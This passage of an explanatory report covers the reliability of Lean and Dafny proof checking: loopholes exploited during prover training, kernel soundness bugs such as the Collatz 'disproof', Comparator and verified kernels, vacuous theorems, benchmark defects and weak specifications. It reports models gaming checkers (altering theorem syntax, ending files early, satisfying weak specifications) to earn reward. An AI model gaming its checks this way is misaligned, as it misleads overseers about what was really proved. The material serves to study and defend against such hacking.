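| Lean doesn't carry out the intended check | Ending the file early; changing Lean's syntax or elaboration; turning off safeguards against circular reasoning |

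The kernel can't detect the patterns in the first row, because the proofs are valid for the altered theorems. In the team's example, the model can make a 2025 Putnam problem about divisors trivial by declaring that every number divides every other. The text of the theorem stays the same. The change adds no axioms, so listing them wouldn't expose it either.

The team wrote a small parser that turns Lean code into a syntax tree, a structured record of the declarations in a file and their parts. The program compares the tree of the original problem with that of the submitted proof and rejects forbidden changes. The team added this check to the reward and restarted training from step 80. They then tested the models from both training runs on 1,024 training problems:

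| Proofs that pass | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Compilation and the check of the target theorem | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Both, plus the syntax-tree check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The second model has 499 valid proofs under the syntax-tree check and the first has 286, although the first looks far better under the old checks. Even after the repair, about 29% of the proofs that passed the first two checks failed the syntax-tree check. Either the second model still cheated fairly often, or the syntax-tree check also rejects some legitimate proofs.

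The pass rate surged like the scores of policies that hacked learned critics, but here the team could list the loopholes and close them with fixed rules.

### Axioms and compiled code

Lean's three standard axioms are propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. Lean's validation guide advises users to confirm that a proof relies on no others. If a proof uses another axiom, the result holds only if that axiom is sound.

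One source of extra axioms is native evaluation, which settles a statement by running a compiled program. This can be much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the kernel accepts the result without checking it. If the compiled program disagrees with its logical definition, a prover can derive a contradiction in Lean and use it to prove any statement.

The security company Trail of Bits found such a disagreement while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses a fault in a text-handling function to "prove" the theorem in a few lines. Anthropic's genuine formalisation takes 13 million lines. Lean's editor marked the false proof as checked, but "#print axioms" listed an axiom from native evaluation in addition to Lean's three standard ones. The Lean team fixed the memory error behind the fault about three hours after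 the report and the remaining mismatch within five days.

Scripts should allow only the three standard axioms, rather than search for a list of bad ones. According to Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation of a checking service, the names of the native-evaluation axioms changed in Lean 4.29. A script that looks only for the old names would miss the new ones. Axiom Math also advises against accepting axioms by a name pattern in untrusted code, because someone could give a harmful axiom a matching name.

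The strict rule rejects some correct proofs. One of LongCat-Flash-Prover's published proof sketches uses native evaluation to confirm that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. A checker that allows only the standard axioms would reject any proof that includes this step. A policy trained with the strict rule can learn to use another tactic instead.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

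The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry" but exploited a bug in the kernel.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the team published a fix one hour after Gopinathan filed the bug.

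The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, which are data types whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type. The kernel did not check certain parts of these definitions, so it could miss an invalid expression. Lean's elaborator would normally have caught the error, but users can write programs that send definitions directly to the kernel.

Some people suggested restricting those programs, but de Moura rejects the idea because an attacker could bypass the elaborator in other ways, such as by writing Lean's compiled files directly. Lean's design treats the elaborator as untrusted, so the kernel has to reject invalid definitions by itself.

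The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. Nanoda did inspect the expression that the official kernel skipped, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that made it accept the expression. A fix for that bug already existed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

Two independent kernels will rarely both make a mistake on the same ordinary proof, but they may both accept a flawed proof that someone built to exploit a bug in each, or that a search selected because it passes both. The kernels may also share a bug. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), the first complete checker for Lean 4 other than the official kernel, was also vulnerable to the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was ported from the official kernel.

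People found more kernel bugs that summer. Patrick Hulin had already found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) describes the fix. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more bugs. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all the mistakes from that search. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug. Two of the five could also get past Comparator, the project's strictest tool, if it used only the official kernel.

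### Comparator and the verified kernels

In May 2025, after the "apply?" fault became known, Jason Rute listed requirements for a secure checker in another thread in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025). It should compare the proved theorem with a reference statement and trace the axioms. It could reject an unusual valid proof but should never accept a false one.

Comparator works along these lines:

1. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file and lists the permitted axioms.
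2. The program builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which isolates any code in it from the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the finished proof terms from the sandbox.
4. Outside the sandbox, it runs the terms through the kernel and confirms that the theorem and the axioms match the trusted file.

Comparator should stop all three groups of cheating patterns from the LongCat training run, because the submitted file can't change the trusted statement. When it uses only one kernel, it doesn't protect against a bug in that kernel. The setup guide on Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists nanoda as an optional second kernel, and the Lean team turned it on by default in Comparator's online version after the Collatz case.

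In October 2026, Lean 4.35.0 added a command that rechecks a whole project in a sandbox, optionally with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean project. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. So if set theory is consistent and con-leche runs correctly, it can't accept a proof of False.

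Such a copy still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which could have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have exactly the same bug as Lean's, so a proof that passes both kernels is much safer to trust. The argument is still partly circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof.

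The verified kernel is also fast. It checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. De Moura notes that the current approach to external checking doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. This is a minor problem for competition proofs, which are short.

### Unfinished proofs get a weaker check

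These defences apply to complete proofs. Partial credit usually depends on whether the elaborator accepts a step, so a search can reward a step that the kernel would reject. For example, the release notes for Lean 4.33.0 describe a bug in which "grind", a tactic for automatic reasoning, could produce a proof that looked finished but failed the kernel's check.

In a search like Bourbaki, if a faulty tactic appears to prove a false conjecture, the branch gets credit for it, and the policy can use the false statement in every later step. The final check rejects the proof, but by then the search may have spent many rounds on the branch.

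A program could reduce this risk by turning each solved conjecture into a separate theorem and having the kernel check it before giving credit. The theorem would have to include all the assumptions that were available at that point. This would take less computation than a kernel check after every tactic, since a proof has fewer conjectures than tactics.

The axiom check is also harder to apply to parts of a proof. LongCat-Flash-Prover has a search mode that splits a theorem into a tree of lemmas. To save space, the program shows the model each proved lemma as an axiom, without its proof. A rule that allows only the three standard axioms would reject these working files, so the program has to put the lemma proofs back before the final check.

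### Checker faults and critic errors

A checker fault is usually easier to correct than a critic's errors. One patch removes the fault for every policy. Because each accepted proof either relies on the fault or doesn't, researchers can go back to saved proofs, as the PutnamBench audit did, and correct the results without rerunning the search. A learned critic that overrates long, elaborate solutions has no single faulty rule to patch. Its developers have to collect new examples and retrain it, and the new version may make different mistakes.

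Until it is fixed, though, a checker fault can do more damage than a critic's overestimate. The overestimate can send the search down the wrong branch, but a proof of False lets a model "prove" any theorem. An audit also finds only the faults it tests for. Looking for sorryAx, for example, would not have exposed the Collatz disproof.

If the policy has already trained on false proofs, correcting the old scores doesn't undo what it has learned. The LongCat team had to go back to step 80 and train again with a stricter reward. Their syntax-tree check was light enough to run during training. Comparator is much slower and would be hard to use on every attempt.

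## Does an accepted proof establish what was meant?

Even a faultless checker verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People have to judge whether that statement expresses the intended problem. If it doesn't, a search can still earn the full reward for proving it.

### A theorem with contradictory assumptions

Suppose a sequence repeats every 12 steps and N is its smallest period, the smallest positive number of steps after which it repeats. A textbook might ask for a proof that N divides 12. Someone could write the exercise in Lean like this, with the last two lines as the proof:

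```
theorem period_divides (f : Nat → Nat) (N : Nat) (hN : 0 < N)
    (hp : ∀ x, f (x + N) = f x)
    (hmin : ∀ M < N, ¬ ∀ x, f (x + M) = f x)
    (h12 : ∀ x, f (x + 12) = f x) : N ∣ 12 := by
  exfalso
  exact hmin 0 hN (fun x => rfl)
```

The assumption hmin should mean that no smaller positive number is a period. But it also covers M = 0, and every sequence repeats after 0 steps, so the assumptions contradict each other. The tactic "exfalso" replaces the goal with False, and the last line proves False by applying hmin to M = 0. Because anything follows from False, the same two tactics would prove any other goal, such as that N divides 13.

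A theorem is vacuous if its assumptions can never all hold. Such a theorem can still pass every check from the previous section. Its proof can avoid "sorry" and extra axioms, and any correct kernel will accept it. Comparator would also find that the theorem matches the trusted file if that file contains the same mistake.

The search therefore gets a reward of 1, as it would for a genuine proof. If the reward shrinks by a factor of γ = 0.9 per step, the empty proof earns 0.9 for finishing at the second step, while a genuine proof with ten tactics earns about 0.39.

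Adding the condition 0 < M to hmin repairs the statement. A constant sequence with N = 1 then satisfies all the assumptions, so they no longer contradict each other.

### Defects in five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a similar, real defect in an early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. That version was meant to state that a period was the smallest one, but its assumptions could never hold, so it had an equally trivial proof.

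Their audit covered 13 released versions of five benchmarks. They wrote programs that look for risky patterns in Lean statements, many of which involve operations that are undefined in ordinary mathematics. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 for natural numbers. If a statement divides by x, the program tries to prove that x can't be 0 and warns if it fails. Other programs search for counterexamples, contradictory assumptions and added axioms.

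The audit produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, but 398 are defects that a program could confirm mechanically:

| Benchmark | Problems | All findings | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, a corrected version | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 244 to 488 | 37 to 193 | 0 to 13 |
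| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

The table leaves out a smaller version of FormalMath, which had six confirmed defects. The totals are not error rates, because many versions share the same problems and one statement can cause several findings. Half of the confirmed defects are axioms in ProverBench. An axiom in a problem file lets a prover cite a fact instead of proving it.

Proof checkers can't determine whether a well-formed statement matches the original problem, and even experts can misjudge this. One ProofNet exercise concerns a linear map on a finite-dimensional space, but the Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional". The theorem also holds in infinite dimensions given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, so the Lean statement is more general than the exercise but still true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, however, write that the theorem needs the finite-dimensional assumption.

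Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to compare 92 Lean statements with the original problems. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real.

Defects can raise or lower a benchmark score. The audit team corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected statements and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores, and pass rates fell when the team tested provers on repaired versions of weak ProofNet statements.

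The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the statements are sound. A perfect score doesn't show this either. The systems that have solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, which the audit did not cover, have shown that all of its statements are provable, but some could still be too easy.

A prover can also reveal a defect by finding a suspiciously easy proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite Paul Erdős's Problem 124, where the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof of a weaker version than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed before then that the version was weaker.

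### Why the prover's own conjectures are different

A prover like Bourbaki writes many formal statements that no person reads. These statements don't widen the gap between what was proved and what was meant, because they are conjectures that only have to help prove the target theorem. Lean checks the proof of each conjecture and every use of it in the main proof. Whether a conjecture helps depends on its formal statement, even if that doesn't match the informal idea behind it.

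Suppose the target theorem is the repaired one, but the policy introduces a general lemma that contains the faulty version of hmin. The policy can prove this lemma in two tactics, but to use it, the policy would have to prove the faulty hmin for some sequence, which is impossible. The lemma therefore can't make the target theorem easier to prove. A reward that counts solved conjectures could still give credit for it, so the lemma might waste part of the search budget.

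If the target theorem uses a definition of "period", that definition is part of what the theorem means, even if an AI system wrote it. Someone therefore has to check every definition the theorem depends on.

### Tests for AI-written Lean code

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a November post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, sets out tests to apply before accepting AI-written Lean code as a reason to trust a theorem.

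The first test is whether the main statement in Lean matches the theorem in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

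A Lean expert can often tell quickly whether a formal statement says what was meant. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Other statements take much longer to check. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom Math's system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The definitions used to state that theorem take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library.

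The post's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in that list. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it. The proof is evidence that the definitions don't leave out one of the groups, because if they did, the theorem would be false and a sound checker would accept no proof. But it isn't evidence against a definition that is too broad, which would make the theorem easier to prove than the real one.

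The second test is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked the post's author to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and the author could compile the code only after Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. According to Xena, nobody had yet run all the tests on many of OpenAI's papers, though the author had no reason to expect failures.

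Reading the definitions matters more when AI systems formalise proofs quickly. People spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about packing spheres, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Anthropic's system produced its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People who write a formal proof by hand read its definitions as they work, but an AI system can finish a proof before anyone has read them.

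Hales discusses Lean's reliability in terms of its logical foundations. Lean uses a type theory, in which every expression has a type and paradoxical objects, such as the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, are syntax errors. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate ordinary set theory into this kind of type theory, and a version of the type theory back into set theory with additional axioms about very large infinite sets. These translations are a good reason to trust Lean's logic about as much as ordinary mathematics, but they don't show whether a particular statement is the intended one.

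### The Navier–Stokes proof in prose and in Lean

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can become singular in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. It published a paper in ordinary prose and a Lean proof. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

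Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but dispute that it also confirms the prose argument it was translated from. An AI system translating a proof into Lean usually keeps revising until Lean accepts it. In doing so, the system can repair a mistake or switch to another argument, and nothing in the process checks that the Lean proof still follows the prose.

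They demonstrated this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original proof was right.

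In OpenAI's work, they found two places where the Lean code proves a different estimate from the paper. The simpler one concerns an operator N, which differentiates a function on a two-dimensional torus in a fixed direction. The paper and the code both bound the inverse of N:

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here, ‖F‖ₘ is the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, and C and K are constants that depend on m. The Lean version is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative of F.

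The paper's estimate looks correct. Its proof splits F into waves with frequencies k. Four additional derivatives make each wave's size shrink like (1 + |k|)⁻⁴, and inverting N loses one power, which leaves (1 + |k|)⁻³. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite whenever the exponent is greater than 2. The Lean proof uses a cruder bound with exponent 4, so it needs a fifth derivative.

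The second mismatch, in a bound on the effect of pressure, is more substantial because the Lean code uses a different argument and reaches a bound that is hard to compare with the paper's. Both mismatches are in intermediate results, which only have to be strong enough to prove the final theorem in Lean, so they don't weaken that theorem. But they matter to readers who want to check the paper's reasoning or reuse one of its lemmas, because Lean has not confirmed these estimates as the paper states them.

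Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will ever stop. If so, no program can translate every possible text faithfully, though one could still translate most ordinary papers well. They also consider translating the Lean proof back into prose, but someone would still have to check that translation and compare its reasoning with the original paper's.

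The title of Reed's (2026) news article, *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, is stronger than the evidence supports. In the article, Hansen calls the prose proof neither wrong nor correct and says both proofs may well work. Circelli objects that formalisation is being used as a substitute for peer review. Reed includes no response from OpenAI. OpenAI's GitHub page describes the code as formalisations of the paper's "results", which need not mean a faithful translation of every argument.

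A separate dispute concerns the choice of theorem. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. Lean can't settle this dispute either, because the disagreement is over whether the official problem captured what mathematicians wanted to know.

### Weak specifications for software

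In software verification, the specification takes the place of the target theorem, and a weak one can be very easy to satisfy. The following Dafny program is supposed to sort a list of integers:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The "ensures" line requires the output to be in order. The program always returns an empty list, which is in order, so Dafny accepts it. Adding "ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)" would rule out this shortcut by requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input. A developer can look for such gaps by testing the specification on wrong answers, such as the empty list for the input [3, 1]. A good specification should accept only [1, 3] for that input.

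Tan trained models with a reward based on whether a program compiled and passed Dafny's verifier. In the first experiments, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs.

Tan then removed tasks with incomplete or easily exploited specifications and let the model revise its programs after reading the verifier's feedback. The pass rate on the filtered tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The difference between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the earlier success was fake, because both the tasks and the training method changed. The filtered result is better evidence that the model learned to write verified programs, although a filter can miss weak specifications.

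The hidden checks in the VerMCTS experiments offer another defence, because a program that proves the wrong property fails them. But someone has to know which property to test and write each check. Good specifications also take time to write. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, had to revise its formal specification many times before it matched the behaviour they wanted.
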